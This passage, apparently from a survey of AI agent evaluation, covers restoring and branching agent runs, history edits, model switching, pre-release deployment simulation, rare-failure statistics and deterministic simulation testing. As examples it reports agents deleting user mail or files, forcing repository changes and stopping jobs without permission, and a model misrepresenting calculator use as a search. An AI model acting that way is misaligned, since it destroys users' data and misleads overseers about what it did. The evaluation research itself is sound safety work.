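Services often recognise a repeated request by an ID that the sender attaches, but a restored agent may write the request again with a new ID. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran trials with a simulated bank. Restoring an agent to just before a payment led to a duplicate payment in all ten trials, compared with none in ten trials without a restore.

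An abandoned run can also leave cached results on the server that runs the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which cached results from an abandoned branch changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request contained none of the abandoned text. Evaluators who run their own model server can clear its cache before continuing, but customers of a hosted service usually can't check what it has kept.

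### What a fidelity report should state

Liu and Lu and Pakhomov and Nijkamp all recommend that researchers publish what they compared, and *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists the information someone would need to return to a recorded decision. Taken together with the failures above, their advice suggests that a report on a restored run should state:

- the step restored, the method used, and any state left out, including random streams, clocks, login tokens and caches
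- the exact model version and sampling settings, along with the agent's full input, tools, memory and permissions at that step
- the run used as the reference, which should be the live run or a separate re-execution and not just another copy of the snapshot
- what had to match, and whether the comparison took place before or after grading
- the number of attempts that matched, differed or never finished
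- whether the check detected differences that the evaluator introduced on purpose
- which outside effects the evaluator simulated, blocked, undid or could not reverse

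## Continuing from a saved state with one thing changed

An evaluator who can restore the mail assistant accurately can test explanations for the deletion. If the missing rule caused it, putting the rule back at step 41, just after the compaction, should make deletions rarer.

### How a branching experiment works

The experiment goes as follows:

1. Restore the run to a chosen step.
2. Change one thing, such as a sentence in the history, and let the agent continue with a live model and working tools. Do this several times.
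3. Continue from the same state just as often without changing anything. These are the control branches.
4. Apply the same oracle to every branch and compare the results.

The original run can't replace the control branches. The evaluator picked it because it failed, so a useless change can appear to work if the new run happens to succeed by luck.

Write xₜ for everything outside the visible history at step *t*: persistent memory, environment state and process state. Let hₜ be the recorded history and h′ₜ the edited one. If Y = 1 means that the failure happened, the effect of the edit is

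> effect = P(Y = 1 | xₜ, h′ₜ) − P(Y = 1 | xₜ, hₜ)

The evaluator estimates the first probability from the edited branches and the second from the control branches. If 4 of 100 branches with the restored rule ended in a deletion, compared with 37 of 100 control branches, the estimated effect would be −33 percentage points. If the outcome is a quantity, such as the number of messages deleted, the evaluator should compare the whole distributions, because an edit could leave the average unchanged but replace many small deletions with a few huge ones.

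Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting both groups from one restored copy, so that any flaw in the copy affects them equally. The comparison is then fair even if the snapshot left something out, but the result applies to the copy and may not explain the original failure. If the evaluator restores each branch separately, the copies must also match each other.

### Direct and total effects

Editing the agent's history does not change the mailbox. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such an experiment measures a *direct effect*, the influence of what the agent reads, given what has already happened. Suppose the assistant emptied a folder at step 50 because the rule was missing. If the evaluator puts the rule back at step 62, the branches show whether the rule would have stopped the next deletion, but not whether it would have saved that folder. Restoring the rule also leaves the assistant with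 a rule against deleting mail and a mailbox from which it has already deleted some. A run that had kept the rule would probably never reach this state.

To measure the *total effect*, the evaluator has to branch before the error had any consequences, or correct both the history and the mailbox. Step 41 is early enough for the missing rule, because the compaction had changed only the prompt and the assistant had not yet acted on the changed prompt. A developer who wants the harness to reload the rule after every compaction should branch there. The direct effect at step 62 is more useful to a developer who plans to show the rule just before each deletion.

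Editing an agent's history does not repair damage the agent has already done to its environment, and that damage can matter a great deal. In ChainSWE, an experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes.

### Four kinds of history edit

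Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort edits to the history into four kinds:

- A *healed history* corrects an error or replaces the record with an error-free one. Putting the mail assistant's rule back is an edit of this kind.
- A *provenance swap* keeps the words and changes who appears to have written them. In one experiment they cite, researchers moved a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected it rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.
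- A *placebo history* has the same length and number of turns but harmless content, which shows whether length alone causes the problem. In repeated games where players can cooperate or cheat, one model cooperated 6.9% of the time with its real history and 97.4% when researchers replaced most of that history with records of cooperation.
- A *counterfactual injection* adds an error, an outdated value or a compaction summary to a run that had none.

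Restoring the rule adds a sentence to the mail assistant's prompt, and any new sentence might make the model more careful. To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of adding a sentence, an evaluator can run a third group of branches with an unrelated sentence of the same length in the same place.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history to run such an experiment and report how closely the restored state matched the original. They would also accept an estimate from a cheaper method that had been checked against experiments of this kind. They object that many papers define a cause as a step whose correction would have changed the outcome, then ask a model to guess the cause from the transcript. Their standard is reasonable for causal claims, but meeting it takes substantial resources, and it is so far only a proposal. They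 have not met it in their own measurements, and they found no earlier experiment that measured and reported how closely restored runs matched the originals.

### Switching models halfway

To save money, some companies use a *router*, a program that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. Researchers often test routers by looking up the chosen model's stored answer. This works for single questions, because the question is the same whichever model answers it. In an agent run, each action affects the next tool result, so switching models at step 20 may make the rest of the log irrelevant.

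*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly this happens, using about 900 runs. The agents used Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-14B at temperature zero and had at most 50 steps to fix each software bug from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Gonuguntla let one model finish each task, then restored the run at 30% and 70% of its length by re-executing the recorded commands in a fresh container. From each point, one branch continued with the other model and a control branch continued with the same one. Exit codes matched the original for 99.99% of the 11,702 re-executed commands, so faulty restoration probably explains little of the result, although matching exit codes don't guarantee identical files.

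These results are for branches that started 30% of the way through. The log counts as valid up to the first action that differs.

| | Differed at the first action | Differed at some point | Share of the log still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, control | 35% | 96% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, switched to 14B | 74% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B, control | 6% | 53% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B, switched to 4B | 77% | 98% | 8% |

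Switching models later did less damage. After a switch to the larger model 70% of the way through, 34% of the remaining log stayed valid, compared with 63% in the matching control. After a switch to the smaller model at the same point, 39% stayed valid, compared with 86% in the matching control.

Every early branch that switched from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B departed from the log, but so did 96% of the controls that kept Qwen3-4B, so the divergence can't all be attributed to the new model. Across both branching points, over 90% of the Qwen3-4B controls diverged, compared with about half of the Qwen3-14B controls. The server stored the models' weights in different low-precision formats, FP8 for Qwen3-4B and AWQ for Qwen3-14B. That may explain the gap, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

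Gonuguntla also scored the switches from logs alone, by predicting that each switched run would end the same way as the second model's own full run. The predictions were right at least 96% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The method missed all three switched runs that fixed their bug and predicted two successes that didn't happen, so it was less accurate than predicting failure every time.

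The evidence about outcomes is weak, because these small models solved only 0% to 3% of tasks in their original runs. A switch changed the outcome five times, while the outcome changed in none of the 359 control branches. But the five changes came from only three tasks, and if switching made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance of all three falling on the switched side. The evidence about actions is much stronger, since the difference between switches and controls appeared in all six sets of runs. But those runs used one harness and one family of models, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

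An evaluator therefore can't use one model's log to score another. The log can supply starting points, but the other model has to continue from them live.

### What a compaction changes

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, restarted AppWorld runs from 590 compactions and continued from each in two ways. In the control branches, the agent kept the text it had just before the compaction. In the others, it got the new summary and the latest turn. They ran three to five branches of each kind per compaction, each up to five actions long, for a total of 4,640 branches.

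At the first action, the summary led to about 11 more blocked actions (ones AppWorld rejected with an error) and about three more repeats of earlier calls per 100 branches. The increase in repeats was larger at the second action. The agent had apparently lost track of what it had done and was looking it up again.

Five actions are too few to show whether the task would have failed. Min and colleagues also warn that counting blocked and repeated actions may miss silent damage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that the experiment re-executed the recorded actions to rebuild each state but did not measure whether the rebuilt states matched. Liu and Lu's trouble with AppWorld's login tokens shows that they may not.

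A test that takes less compute samples only the next action, without carrying it out. Min and colleagues used 24 samples per prompt to compare the agent's choices with those it made when it had the full history. On a scale from 0 (the same distribution of actions) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was 0.149 when the prompt kept the newest part of the history word for word, 0.233 when a summary covered that part, and 0.289 when the prompt left it out. The summary thus preserved only about 40% of the benefit of keeping the text. This test can't show whether the agent would recover later.

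*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, let the branches run to the end. It tested 197 compactions from 82 runs, with nine branches per group and no further compaction in either group. In the 15 runs that had originally failed, 43 of 67 compactions left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and four raised it. Across all 197, only 11 lowered it by more than 50 percentage points, but 151 made the remaining run longer, usually by a few steps. The team also proves that adding up these separate effects over a run gives the average total effect of compaction.

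Compactions also lowered the success rate in 27 of 130 cases from runs that had originally succeeded. Some of these drops are probably noise, because even if both groups really succeeded 90% of the time, comparing nine branches from each would show a drop about one time in three. Chance doesn't easily explain the 11 large drops, or why drops were five times as common as gains in the failed runs.

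The team used the harmful cases to rewrite the instructions for writing summaries. On a separate AppWorld set, the share of tasks solved in all three runs then rose from 68.5% to 79.8%, about the same as without compaction (78.6%). This suggests the team had found real faults in the summaries by branching.

For the mail assistant, comparing runs that continue from the full history with runs that continue from the summary would show whether compaction made deletions more likely. Adding only the missing rule to the summary would test the narrower claim that its absence was the reason.

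### Finding the step that mattered

An evaluator who has no theory about the cause can try changing each step in turn. *Causal Agent Replay* describes five changes: draw the agent's action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch models. Drawing an action again requires no guess about what went wrong, but the model then has to produce every later reply again too. If the evaluator redraws the mail assistant's action at step 45, the reply at step 62 is also redrawn, so step 45 can seem important even if it had nothing to do with the deletion.

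The tool therefore picks the latest step at which a new draw still clearly changes the outcome. That step is the last chance to avoid the failure and might be step 62, but a developer might care more about the compaction at step 40.

Some failures require two mistakes. In one test case, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Both did in the recorded run, but each goes wrong only 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either step alone lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, so each seems responsible for 70 percentage points. Redrawing both lowers it to 9%, a drop of 91 points rather than 140, so adding the two effects counts part of the improvement twice.

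The *Shapley value* avoids this by averaging a step's effect over every order in which the evaluator could redraw the steps. Here, redrawing a step removes 70 points if it is done first and 21 if it is done second (from 30% to 9%), so each step gets the average, 45.5. The tool's estimates were 44 and 45, and close to zero for a third, irrelevant step. The calculation therefore works on invented cases with known causes, but the paper does not test it on failures of real agents.

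In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used real model calls. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop and asked each model to choose one step and one replacement action. They then restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue, in five separate branches. Five control branches repeated the agent's own action at the same step. Before each branch, the software checked that every re-executed action gave exactly the same result as in the original run.

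Grok 4.7 did best, with a success rate 51.3 points above its controls, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the controls, the chance of recovery depended on where the branch started. When the agent's own action was repeated, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time from a random step, but only about 4.5% of the time from the steps Grok chose. Control branches therefore have to start from the same step as the changed ones.

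In one 44-step run, the agent paid a customer's refunds but sent an email that failed the shop's check. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five branches, compared with one of five controls. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its branches succeeded, compared with three of its five controls, so the change made a recoverable run worse.

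A successful repair doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original cause, because an agent can recover if someone makes it read a document it should have opened 20 steps earlier. Canale and Soulis also kept only tasks that an agent failed in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered from, so their sample leaves out rare failures, which might include the mail assistant's deletion.

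Knowing that a run failed also makes diagnosis easier. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success by 45.2 points when it could read the whole failed run, but by 30.6 points when it had to follow the same runs as they happened and choose when to step in.

Researchers can also make a successful run fail. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, was built by inserting one error per run into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. Each failure therefore has a known error, but some of these runs might have failed anyway. In *Repair or Resample?*, about half of the reruns of successful runs failed. Control branches from the same step, without the inserted error, would show how many failures to expect by chance. Inserted errors can also leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the collection's agent systems, the recorded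 reasoning stops at the error, so a model could locate the error without understanding it.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

AI companies have begun to use recorded conversations as starting points for testing models before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes the first part of a real conversation with an earlier model (the *prefix*) and has the new model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and OpenAI uses the grades to forecast how often each kind will occur after release.

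Williams and colleagues checked such forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. When smaller changes were included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15.

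However, the method failed its main preregistered test. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The team had revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

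The old model wrote its half of every prefix, so a new model might have answered earlier questions differently, and users might then have responded differently too. To test how much this matters, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. They estimate that if the test setup had matched the real service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the real service.

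This is reassuring for single replies in a chat, but less so for agents. An agent's history is mostly its own actions and their results, and in Gonuguntla's experiment most early switches immediately led to a different action. A new model in the mail assistant might never reach the old model's step 62. Testing it from there would show what it does in that situation, but not how often it would get there.

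Tools add another difficulty, since developers don't want an unreleased model to act on live systems. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn, and used another model to imitate the tools. A third model then tried to tell the imitation from the real session. It failed 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of outside services. The original session helps less when the new model takes a different path, which is when a new kind of failure is most likely to appear.

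When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, its misbehavior rates were close to the real ones. This suggests that the tools were imitated accurately, but it can't show how well the method predicts a different model's misbehavior rates.

Models seldom recognise recorded conversations as tests, which gives these conversations a clear advantage over invented tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests. Outside evaluators can use public conversations, though with less accuracy. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

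OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it could miss an agent that very occasionally deletes someone's mail. Anthropic has tried starting much closer to the failure. According to *Claude Code*, a set of third-party notes on its tests, the company took internal coding sessions in which a model had deleted files, forced changes to a code repository or stopped jobs without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive action and let models continue from there.

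This produces many more chances to fail per run, but it can't measure how often a model reaches such a point. The old model needs control branches here too, because Anthropic selected only sessions that ended badly, and the old model might also behave better on a second attempt.

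## Estimating how often a failure occurs

Suppose an evaluator reruns the mail assistant until it deletes the messages again, which happens on the third try. The evaluator still knows little about how often the deletion occurs, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.8% to 84%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that safety-critical fields set target probabilities for catastrophic failures. To compare an agent with such a target, an evaluator needs an estimate of the rate and of its uncertainty.

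### How many runs it takes

If each run fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of failures *K* in *n* runs follows the binomial distribution:

> P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the *rule of three*. If *n* runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the assistant could still be deleting mail in nearly 1% of sessions. Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that no trial patient had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

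The formula also gives the number of runs needed to see a rare failure. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at 2,995 runs. At 62 steps each, that is about 186,000 model calls. If exactly one of those runs fails, the 95% interval for the rate still extends from less than 0.001% to about 0.19%.

When each run uses a lot of resources, an evaluator may have only a few branches to work with. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot controllers, restores a saved state and runs a few branches from it. If *k* of *n* branches recover, it estimates the chance of recovery from the low end of a Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) distribution, so that a few lucky recoveries can't make the state look safe. A cautious estimate of a failure rate uses the high end of that rate's distribution.

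These bounds assume that the runs are independent and the oracle is reliable. On a deterministic server, 3,000 runs with the same seed count as one run, and runs that share a memory folder can influence each other. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the bound after *n* clean runs doubles to 6/*n*.

### More runs or more tasks

The 3/n bound applies to the task that the evaluator repeated. Users will give the assistant many different tasks, and some will be riskier than others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average over *M* randomly chosen tasks with *N* runs each:

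> Var(average) = ( τ² + E[ p(1 − p) ] / N ) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between tasks. Extra runs per task shrink only the other term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

On ordinary benchmarks, repeated runs make an estimate of average performance only slightly more precise. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that on coding problems, unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by at most about 14% for the median model. On about 80% of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five.

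An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every task fails once in 1,000 runs, in which case repeating a few tasks is almost as informative as trying new ones. It could also mean that one task in 1,000 always fails, in which case only trying new tasks improves the estimate.

Comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks still requires repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. An apparent improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

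### At least once or every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ
>
> pass^k = sᵏ

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a maths problem with a proof checker because the user can discard the failed attempts. Safety evaluations usually need pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, where success means that nothing harmful happened. If an assistant deletes a user's mail in one session, safe behaviour in the others doesn't undo the harm. With a 1% failure rate and independent sessions, pass@100 is practically 100%, but the chance that all 100 sessions are safe is 37%. In an attack test, where "success" means that the attack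 worked, pass@k is the relevant measure because an attacker can keep trying.

To estimate these from *N* runs with *c* successes, Milletarì and Kundu use:

> pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)
>
> pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average. If 18 of 20 runs were safe, that shortcut gives 59% for five safe runs in a row, while the formula gives 55%. After 20 clean runs, both methods give 100% with an estimated standard error of zero, although the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

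The choice of measure can hide a real difference between agents. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on five kinds of business task. Its single-attempt success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the task. With five attempts allowed, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared.

An agent's average score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall scores across five identical runs had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time.

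### Splitting a failure into stages

Most of the 2,995 runs in the example above would never come close to a deletion. *Splitting* concentrates the work on the runs that do. The evaluator defines stages on the way to the failure, saves a snapshot whenever a run reaches one, and starts several branches from it. The failure rate is the product of the conditional rates, where pⱼ is the chance of reaching stage *j* for a run that has reached the stage before it:

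> p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Physicists invented the method to estimate how much radiation passes through a shield, as L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, recount. Here is how it might work for the mail assistant, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Branches started | Reached the stage | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary at step 40 omits the rule | 300 from the beginning | 60 | 20% |
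| Mail server times out at step 61 | 300, five from each of 60 snapshots | 15 | 5% |
| Assistant deletes the messages at step 62 | 300, 20 from each of 15 snapshots | 30 | 10% |

The estimated rate is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The three stages cover 40, 21 and 1 steps, so the whole procedure takes as many steps as 300 full runs. If all the branches were independent, the standard error would be about 33% of the estimate:

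> (relative standard error)² ≈ Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ) / (n pⱼ)

Plain sampling would need about 9,400 full runs for the same precision.

But the branches are not independent. Branches from one snapshot share their whole history, and some snapshots may be much more likely than others to lead to a deletion. If two branches from the same snapshot have outcomes with correlation ρ, and each snapshot has *b* branches, then:

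> effective number of branches = n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 branches in the last stage give about as much information as 45 independent ones. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that the product is still right on average, but the 33% error estimate is then too low. The evaluator can get a more realistic estimate by repeating the procedure from the beginning several times and measuring how much the product varies.

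If every branch comes from a single snapshot, the result applies only to that snapshot. Rates can vary a lot between snapshots of the same run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) lists the expected success rates of failed coding runs when they are restarted from different steps. One run had an expected success rate of 62% from step 7 and 12% from step 32.

Splitting also requires complete snapshots and fresh random numbers in every branch. Every route to the failure has to pass through the chosen stages, or the estimate will be too low. In the example, the estimate would leave out any deletion without a timeout. If no branch reaches the next stage, the estimate is zero, but again the true rate may still be higher.

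Choosing the stages is the hardest part when nobody knows how the failure comes about. In an idealised analysis, L'Ecuyer and colleagues find that each stage should have a probability of about 14%, but an evaluator still needs a measure of progress towards the failure. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often chatbots violate safety policies, says that no natural measure exists for this problem and learns one from data.

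Evidence from language models comes mostly from problems far simpler than agent runs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal activations of models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's top choice, which happened at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the best existing method on two of the three models and nearly matched it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the existing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The heavier penalty would suit an evaluator who worries more about missing a catastrophic failure than about raising a false alarm.

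### Comparing two versions under the same noise

A developer who adds an instruction against deletions may care less about the exact failure rate than about whether the instruction lowered it. With *common random numbers*, the evaluator runs both versions with the same random draws, so that neither gets better luck. Let A be 1 if the old version fails and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the new version. Then:

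> Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Separate random draws make the covariance zero. Shared draws usually make it positive, which reduces the variance of the difference without changing its average.

In the earlier example of Gumbel-max sampling, one extra word lowered the chance of "delete" from 19% to 8%. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between the two versions is 0.19 × 0.81 + 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.228. With shared noise, the new version picks "delete" only in draws where the old one does too. The two versions therefore differ in 11% of draws, and the variance is 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.098. The evaluator needs 57% fewer draws with shared noise for the same precision.

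*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real models. In a comparison of two small Llama models on computer science questions, shared noise gave the same accuracy with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models but disappeared for very different ones. The models must share a vocabulary, and the evaluator must control the sampler.

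Those computer science answers were single letters, whereas an agent writes thousands of tokens. Once two runs have produced different text, the same random number may pick a word in one run and part of a tool call in the other, so sharing random numbers becomes less useful. An evaluator can still make the simulated environment's random events the same in both runs, such as which mail requests time out, even if the model's provider doesn't accept a seed.

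Shared noise is safe for estimating the difference between two failure rates, but it can change rankings that are based on which model's answer a judge prefers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that a Llama model and its 8-bit version tied for first place with separate noise, but the original ranked first alone with shared noise.

### Reweighting runs from another version

*Importance sampling* estimates one model's failure rate from runs of another model, usually one that fails more often. Each run gets a weight that corrects for the difference:

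> estimated rate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Yᵢ
>
> w = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ, rₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ, rₜ)

Yᵢ is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 otherwise, π is the model under test, and *q* is the model that produced the runs. The probabilities of the tools' responses cancel out if the environment works the same way for both models. Suppose an unsafe version of the mail assistant deletes mail in 50 of 100 runs, and the original model was 50 times less likely to produce each of those 50 runs. Each has a weight of 0.02, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 100, or 1%.

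Importance sampling lets an evaluator estimate how often one model fails from runs logged with another. The evaluator needs the probability of every sampled token under both models, which excludes hosted models that don't return these probabilities. The model that produced the runs must also have some chance of producing every failure that the tested model could produce.

Long runs are a more basic problem because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose that at each step the logged model chose between two actions with equal probability, while the tested model would choose one of them 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the average of its square grows by a factor of 1.04. Dividing the number of runs by that average gives a rough effective sample size. For 1,000 logged runs, it is about 88 after 62 steps and less than one after 200, because a few runs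 with enormous weights determine the estimate.

The method works well for short replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe versions of five open-weight models by shifting their internal activations. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also showed that testing one reply per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. The tests covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

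*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trained the unsafe version instead, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, this method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The largest model tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters. The paper warns that training can favour the easiest routes to a failure and neglect others. The weights in a sample may then look stable even though the estimate is much too low, because the sample contains none of the neglected routes.

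### Forecasting from a small sample

Even if every test prompt seems safe, an evaluator may still be able to predict the risk from a much larger set of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts how likely the riskiest prompt in the larger set is to produce the behavior.

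Forecasts based on 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts in 86% of tests involving dangerous chemical or biological information. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, and small differences in wording can matter. The estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% when Angell and colleagues had another model reword the request.

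To save compute, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. That method doesn't work for a deletion late in a run, because its probability depends on dozens of replies and tool results. An evaluator would have to estimate the probability by branching from many saved states, and a state where all 100 branches end safely gives no score to plot on the line.

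## Running agents in a deterministic simulated world

Record and replay needs a run that has already failed. To find new failures, an evaluator has to generate many runs and be able to repeat any of them. *Deterministic simulation* allows both, because a single seed determines everything that happens in the simulated world.

### A database cluster in one thread

FoundationDB is a database that spreads its data over many machines. According to *A Culture of Correctness*, its developers built and tested it entirely in simulation for the first 18 months, during which it never sent a packet over a real network.

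The simulator runs every machine in the cluster as part of one program with a single thread:

1. A simulated machine runs until it has to wait for a message, a disk or a timer.
2. The simulator finds the next event that is due, moves the simulated clock forward to it, and runs whichever machine was waiting for it.
3. Whenever something could vary, such as a packet's delay or the moment a machine crashes, the simulator draws a number from a seeded generator.

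The network, the disks and the clock are simulated by ordinary code in memory, and only one simulated machine runs at a time, so the operating system's scheduling can't affect the result. If a test fails, a developer can rerun it with the same seed and get the same events in the same order.

The clock can skip idle periods, so simulated time passes faster than real time, usually by a factor of about ten according to FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*. FoundationDB's developers run tens of thousands of simulations every night and have competed to invent failures that expose bugs quickly. The winning failure, "swizzle-clogging", cuts off a random group of machines one by one over a few seconds and then reconnects them in a random order.

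Some rare conditions arise inside the program itself. Developers make these more common in simulation by adding a hook called BUGGIFY to the code. For example, a hook can make the simulator insert a ten-second delay 1% of the time. Two such delays might almost never coincide in a real cluster. In simulation, if each run passes both hooks once and the draws are independent, they coincide in one run in 10,000, or a few times a night at FoundationDB's pace.

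A seed reproduces a failure only while the code stays the same. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) explains that after a change, the old seed may produce a completely different run, so developers should turn the failure into a separate test. It also quotes Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB's simulator, on how easy it is to build a simulator that seems to test a lot but explores very little. Most of the work at FoundationDB went into finding out what the tests had missed.

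### How much of the machine to simulate

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, simulates only the network, storage and time. The real database code runs on top of these, with several copies of the database (*replicas*) in one process. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing*, from August 2026, describes how the simulator also reads each replica's internal state. Whenever a replica commits a request, the simulator checks that the request matches what the other replicas committed at the same position. It can also detect a replica that is stuck while the others keep the database running, which a test that only observes the database from outside would miss.

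This works because TigerBeetle's engineers designed the database to be deterministic. Antithesis, a testing company, offers a service for programs that aren't deterministic. Its *Verify every pull request* describes a deterministic *hypervisor*, software that runs a virtual computer. The hypervisor runs the customer's whole system on one processor core and works with any program compiled for x86 processors. It controls the processor, the clock, the random devices and the network between the programs.

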